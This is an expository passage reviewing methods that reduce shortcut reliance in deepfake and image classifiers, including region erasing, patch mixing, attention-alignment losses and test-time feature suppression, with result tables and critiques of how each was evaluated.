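The method covers the most sensitive point with a rectangle of random noise, then does the same to the most sensitive point still visible, until there are three rectangles. The network then trains on the covered picture, so it has to rely on other parts of the picture. The method recomputes the map throughout training, so each step runs the network forwards and backwards twice instead of once.

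The researchers measured the share of fakes a detector caught when it flagged only one real face in 10,000. On new pictures from the same collection as the training data, covering regions chosen with the heatmap during training raised that share from 87.2% to 95.5%. Covering a single random region raised it to 92.6%, so most of the gain did not depend on the heatmap. The size of the rectangles also needs tuning. On a small training set with only eight source faces, small rectangles improved the detector's area under the ROC curve, while large ones made it slightly worse.

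Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generalizable Deepfake Detection by Primary Region Regularization*, tested a similar idea on unfamiliar datasets. They combined Grad-CAM maps from three detectors to find the regions that detectors tend to rely on, then blacked out a varying share of those regions in about half the training pictures. They trained on FaceForensics++ and averaged the area under the curve over three other datasets:

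| Regions covered in training | Xception | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 62.9% |
| Random rectangles | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| Randomly chosen facial features | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| Regions from the heatmaps | 67.3% | 71.7% |

Random rectangles produced about half as much gain as the heatmaps for Xception and less than a fifth as much for EfficientNet. Some of the heatmaps' advantage may come from covering the face more reliably, since a random rectangle can miss it. In the same comparison, Wang and Deng's method averaged 64.0%, better than the ordinary Xception network it builds on but still poor.

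Neither method checks whether the erased region is a shortcut. If a detector relies on real signs of tampering around the mouth, erasing the mouth may remove most of the evidence of forgery while the picture keeps its "fake" label. The detector could then learn to use the person's hair or clothes instead. Erasing is safer when an intervention has already shown that the region contains a shortcut.

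### Shuffling and mixing patches

Fu and colleagues designed their training method to counter the two biases they had found in face-forgery detectors, towards the centre of the picture and towards irrelevant content such as clothes. It has two parts:

- **Shuffling** divides the grid of patches into four blocks and rearranges them at random. It also crops and stretches the position codes, which tell the network where each patch is. A mouth may therefore appear in any quarter of the grid, but the fine detail within each block stays intact.
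- **Mixing** discards 30% of a picture's patch tokens partway through the network and replaces them with tokens from another picture with the same label. The label stays correct, but the combination of face, hair and background changes.

Two extra loss terms train the network to produce similar features and predictions for the original, shuffled and mixed versions of each picture. The method needs no masks or annotations, and it adds no computation after training because the network then processes only the original picture.

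The researchers trained on FaceForensics++ and tested on four other datasets. They also switched from the baseline's training to LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. The areas under the curve show how much each change contributed:

| Training | Celeb-DF | DFDC Preview | DFDC | DFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.4% | 82.5% | 76.1% | 90.0% |
| LoRA only | 90.7% | 86.0% | 78.3% | 93.1% |
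| LoRA and shuffling | 90.5% | 87.7% | 80.3% | 92.3% |
| LoRA and mixing | 91.3% | 87.3% | 81.0% | 95.0% |
| LoRA, shuffling and mixing | 93.1% | 88.1% | 81.2% | 95.5% |

On average, LoRA added 2.8 points, and shuffling and mixing together added another 2.5. Comparing the full method with the baseline would therefore make shuffling and mixing, which target the two biases, look about twice as effective as they were. Mixing helped on all four datasets, while shuffling without mixing did slightly worse than LoRA alone on two of them.

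Mixing tokens worked best in the middle layers. By then the tokens have already exchanged information, so a token from the mouth may also contain information about the hair. Mixing therefore separates content from forgery less cleanly than putting the same forged face on a new background would.

### Penalising attention outside the evidence

A more direct approach is to add a term to the training error that grows when the network's attention map differs from an evidence mask. Xiao and colleagues did this for detectors of AI-generated pictures, using the flaws that their annotators had outlined in the X-AIGD dataset:

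$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,(A_{ij} - E_{ij})^2, \qquad W_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } E_{ij} > 0 \\ \lambda & \text{if } E_{ij} = 0 \end{cases}$$

The sum runs over an $h \times w$ grid of patches. $A_{ij}$ is the patch's value in a gradient-weighted rollout map for the detector's output, and $E_{ij}$ is the share of the patch that annotators marked as flawed. Squaring the difference penalises a large mismatch much more than several small ones. The weight $W_{ij}$ is 1 for patches that contain a flaw and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, for clean patches. For real photographs, $E_{ij}$ is zero everywhere.

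Suppose a fake picture has four patches with attention values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and a flaw covers half of the first patch. That patch contributes $(0.8 - 0.5)^2 = 0.09$. The clean patches contribute 0.36, 0.04 and 0.01 before weighting. With $\lambda$ at 0.4, they add 0.164 in total, so the average over the four patches is about 0.064. With $\lambda$ at 1, the average would be 0.125.

The lower weight lets the detector use some evidence outside the outlines, such as a generator's upsampling pattern. Xiao and colleagues found that values of 0.4 or 0.6 gave the best balance between missed fakes and false alarms. The full training error is the usual classification error plus $\beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, with $\beta$ set to 0.1 in the main experiment.

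#### Does it matter what the mask shows?

The researchers fine-tuned DINOv2 on pictures from five generators and tested it on X-AIGD and three other datasets. They compared the flaw masks with no mask and with masks of the most eye-catching object, which a separate program produced. The accuracies are averages over ten training runs:

| Mask | X-AIGD | Synthbuster | Chameleon | Community Forensics |
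|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 69.1% | 71.4% | 69.7% |
| Salient object | 86.6% | 71.2% | 68.4% | 69.2% |
| Flaws | 87.1% | 72.1% | 71.2% | 69.8% |

The salient-object masks are the important control. Any mask restricts what the network can learn, which alone might reduce overfitting. Visible flaws are also often on objects, such as a person's hands, so flaw masks might help just by directing attention to objects. If object masks worked equally well, outlining the flaws would have had no added benefit.

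On Synthbuster, flaw masks gained 3.0 points and object masks gained 2.1, so most of the gain did not require anyone to outline flaws. On Chameleon, object masks lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, while flaw masks left it almost unchanged. The location of the flaws therefore seems to matter, but the benefit over ordinary training is clear on only one of the three unfamiliar datasets.

A second experiment added two more controls, a random region and a large region without flaws. It used LoRA and plain rollout, which made training more stable. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with no mask, in percentage points:

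| Mask | X-AIGD | Synthbuster | Chameleon | Community Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random region | −0.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| Region without flaws | −1.5 | −0.6 | −2.4 | −0.6 |
| Salient object | −0.9 | +0.2 | −2.0 | +0.3 |
| Flaws | +0.9 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.6 |

Only the flaw masks helped on every dataset. This is better evidence that the content of the mask matters, though the gain on Synthbuster shrank from 3.0 points to 0.6.

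Part of the gains could come from the detector labeling pictures as fake more readily. Its false alarms were rare compared with the fakes it missed, so labeling more pictures as fake could raise accuracy even if the detector had not learned to use any new evidence. The area under the ROC curve would help to rule this out because it doesn't depend on a cutoff.

The heatmaps changed much more than the accuracy. Their intersection over union with the flaws rose from 0.5% to 14.0%. Most of that rise came from larger highlighted regions, since the original maps highlighted an area only about 2% as large as the flaws. Pixel precision, the share of the highlighted area that falls on flaws, rose from 24.4% to 37.2%. This is a real improvement in the maps, but training had rewarded the network for producing nearly this kind of map.

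### Using human judgments as a guide

Flaw masks are expensive because annotators have to outline every flaw carefully. *I-SPAI* (Hrvatič, Peer and colleagues) collected rougher annotations from 435 people. Each participant saw pairs of faces, one real and one self-blended, and picked the fake. They then marked suspicious cells on a 10 by 10 grid and said whether the problem was texture, colour, a facial feature or a visible boundary. The dataset has 2,880 pairs, most with about two annotations.

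The researchers trained detectors with these annotations in several ways and tested them on four unfamiliar datasets. An ordinary detector averaged an area under the curve of 81.2%, and one also trained to name the type of flaw averaged 81.7%. The best result, 82.2%, came from a network that first predicts where people would mark the face, then classifies the picture using the features behind that prediction. Directly penalising differences between the detector's heatmap and the human marks, the method closest to that of Xiao and colleagues, gave 80.4%. These differences are small, given that the standard error of the averages is about 0.6 points.

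The comparison is also uneven. The ordinary detector started from a network trained on ImageNet, while the versions just described had also been pretrained on self-blended faces. For the version that names flaws, this pretraining raised the average from 79.8% to 81.7%, a gain larger than the best method's lead over the ordinary detector. Testing a detector with the same pretraining but no human annotations would show whether the annotations helped.

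Another useful control would replace the human marks with the blending masks, which the program generates anyway when it makes self-blended faces. If those masks worked as well, the benefit would come from showing the model where the forgery is, and human perception would have added nothing.

The best network's predicted maps did not reliably highlight the forged region. For pictures it classified as real, the maps were bright on the background. Hrvatič and colleagues suggest that the network uses a lack of suspicious facial regions as evidence that a picture is real. A detector can therefore improve slightly without producing maps that a person would find convincing.

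### Suppressing regions at test time

Achara and colleagues also tried to reduce reliance on shortcuts without retraining the audited network. Their method uses the shortcut and task maps from the three-model comparison. It removes the overlap between the two maps, rescales both to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the network's internal features at each location $i$ by:

$$\gamma_i = (1 - S_i)(1 + T_i)$$

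$S_i$ is the shortcut map and $T_i$ is the task map. The method reduces a patch with $S_i = 0.8$ and $T_i = 0.1$ to 22% of its normal strength, and amplifies one with $S_i = 0$ and $T_i = 0.5$ by 50%. In a vision transformer, it scales the values that patches pass to other tokens in all twelve layers.

The most effective version used the average maps of groups of similar pictures. The researchers also recomputed the maps after each change and suppressed the remaining shortcut regions, for five rounds in total. The table compares the gap between the best and worst combinations of label and attribute, in percentage points, for vision transformers:

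| Dataset | Biased network | One round | Five rounds | Network trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 23.7 | 19.7 | 13.9 | 7 |
| Chest X-rays | 36.9 | 24.1 | 16.6 | 10 |
| Waterbirds | 41.6 | 31.9 | 23.9 | 6 |
| Tissue samples | 31.6 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 11 |
| Skin lesions | 38.2 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 14 |

One round reduced the gap on all five datasets and raised overall accuracy by between 0.3 and 3.7 points. The size of the benefit varied between training runs, especially for faces, X-rays and skin lesions. For convolutional networks, one round barely helped on X-rays and skin lesions. Tissue samples and skin lesions are difficult because the shortcut is the source of the picture, which can affect colour and texture across the whole image.

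To check whether location matters, the researchers shuffled the suppression map so that it weakened random patches. For vision transformers, the gap stayed about the same or widened. But the shuffled version only suppressed features, while the main method also amplified task regions, so shuffling both maps would have been a fairer control.

They also covered the eighth of each picture's cells with the highest shortcut values. On Waterbirds, this barely changed the transformer's accuracy or its gap, although the network clearly relied on the background. The likely reason is that most of the water or forest remained visible. Suppressing features throughout the picture had a larger effect.

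The main drawback is that the method needs a reference network trained on balanced data, and that network already has a smaller gap than the repaired one, so anyone who can train it could use it instead. Test-time suppression might still be worthwhile if there were enough balanced data to produce a useful map but too little to train a good classifier. These experiments don't test that case, because the balanced training sets were nearly as large as the biased ones.

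### A better map with the same decision

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) shows how far an attention map can change without changing performance. Knights fine-tuned a vision transformer on 10,000 photographs with records of where people looked, collected with a mouse-based substitute for eye tracking. The training loss penalised differences between the network's rollout map and the human map. It also penalised changes to the final state of the CLS token, which the classifier uses to choose a label. Knights kept the final classification step fixed.

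As a control, Knights trained another network on the same human maps but paired each photograph with the map for a different photograph. The network trained on the correct pairs matched human attention better than both this control and the original network. The comparison with the control shows that it learned something specific to each photograph, beyond a general tendency such as attending to the centre. It also gave slightly more attention per pixel to small objects than to large ones, as people do, while the original network did the reverse.

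Accuracy hardly changed on ordinary photographs, on corrupted ones, or on ObjectNet, a test set with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. The evidence favoured no difference over some difference by factors of 89 to 243. Knights presents this as making attention more human-like without reducing accuracy. The same procedure failed on a convolutional network, where the maps became less human-like and accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%.

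Unchanged accuracy is less encouraging for someone trying to remove a shortcut. The training kept the CLS token close to its original state, so if the original network used the background to choose a label, the new one probably still does, even though its map looks more human. If the new attention had reduced reliance on backgrounds, we might have expected better results on ObjectNet. The study did not aim to remove shortcuts, but it shows why a better map doesn't prove that a shortcut is gone.

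#### How a network can satisfy the penalty

A patch's influence depends on both its attention weight and the value it passes on, so a penalty that lowers the weight may not lower the influence. Suppose the CLS token gives a hospital tag a weight of 0.2, and each unit of weight adds 1 to the pneumonia score, so the tag adds 0.2. A penalty on attention to the tag might reduce the weight to 0.02. If training also makes the value ten times as large, the tag still adds 0.2, but the raw attention map is almost dark there. Plain rollout can miss this too, because it uses only the weights.

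Gradient-weighted maps are harder to fool by shrinking an attention weight and enlarging the value it multiplies. If the weight falls tenfold and the value grows tenfold, the gradient of the score with respect to the weight also grows tenfold, so the product of the weight and the gradient stays at 0.2. This favours the gradient-weighted penalty in Xiao and colleagues' main experiment over the plain rollout in their second. But neither can remove a cue that is present everywhere. If all the fake pictures share a compression trace, the outlined flaws contain it too, and the detector can use it while attending to the right places.

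#### Which studies tested more than the map

Some of the studies altered the pictures or the network. Achara and colleagues changed the network's features and measured the effect on pictures where the attribute no longer predicted the label. Wang and Deng replaced parts of fake faces with pixels from real ones. On Celeb-DF, replacing the eyes lowered the ordinary detector's area under the curve from 99.9% to 70.0%, while the detector trained with erasing still scored 93.4%. This suggests that the detector trained with erasing relied less on the eyes alone, although the pasted pixels may have left new edges that it could detect.

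Xiao, Fu, Cheng, Hrvatič and their colleagues relied mainly on tests with unfamiliar datasets. These measure what the detector does, so they are stronger evidence than a new heatmap. But a higher score does not show which shortcut the detector has stopped using, since it may have learned to use additional evidence while keeping the old cue. A shortcut can also work on several datasets, as blending edges do for face swaps. Knights comes closest to relying on the heatmap alone, because the accuracy tests could show only that performance had not changed.

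The most direct way to check whether retraining removed the shortcut is to repeat the intervention that first confirmed it. Suppose pasting the hospital tag onto a healthy patient's X-ray raised the predicted probability of pneumonia from 5% to 60% before retraining. If it still raises the probability from 5% to 55% afterwards, and pasting other patches has little effect, the classifier still relies on the tag, even if its new heatmap highlights only the lungs.
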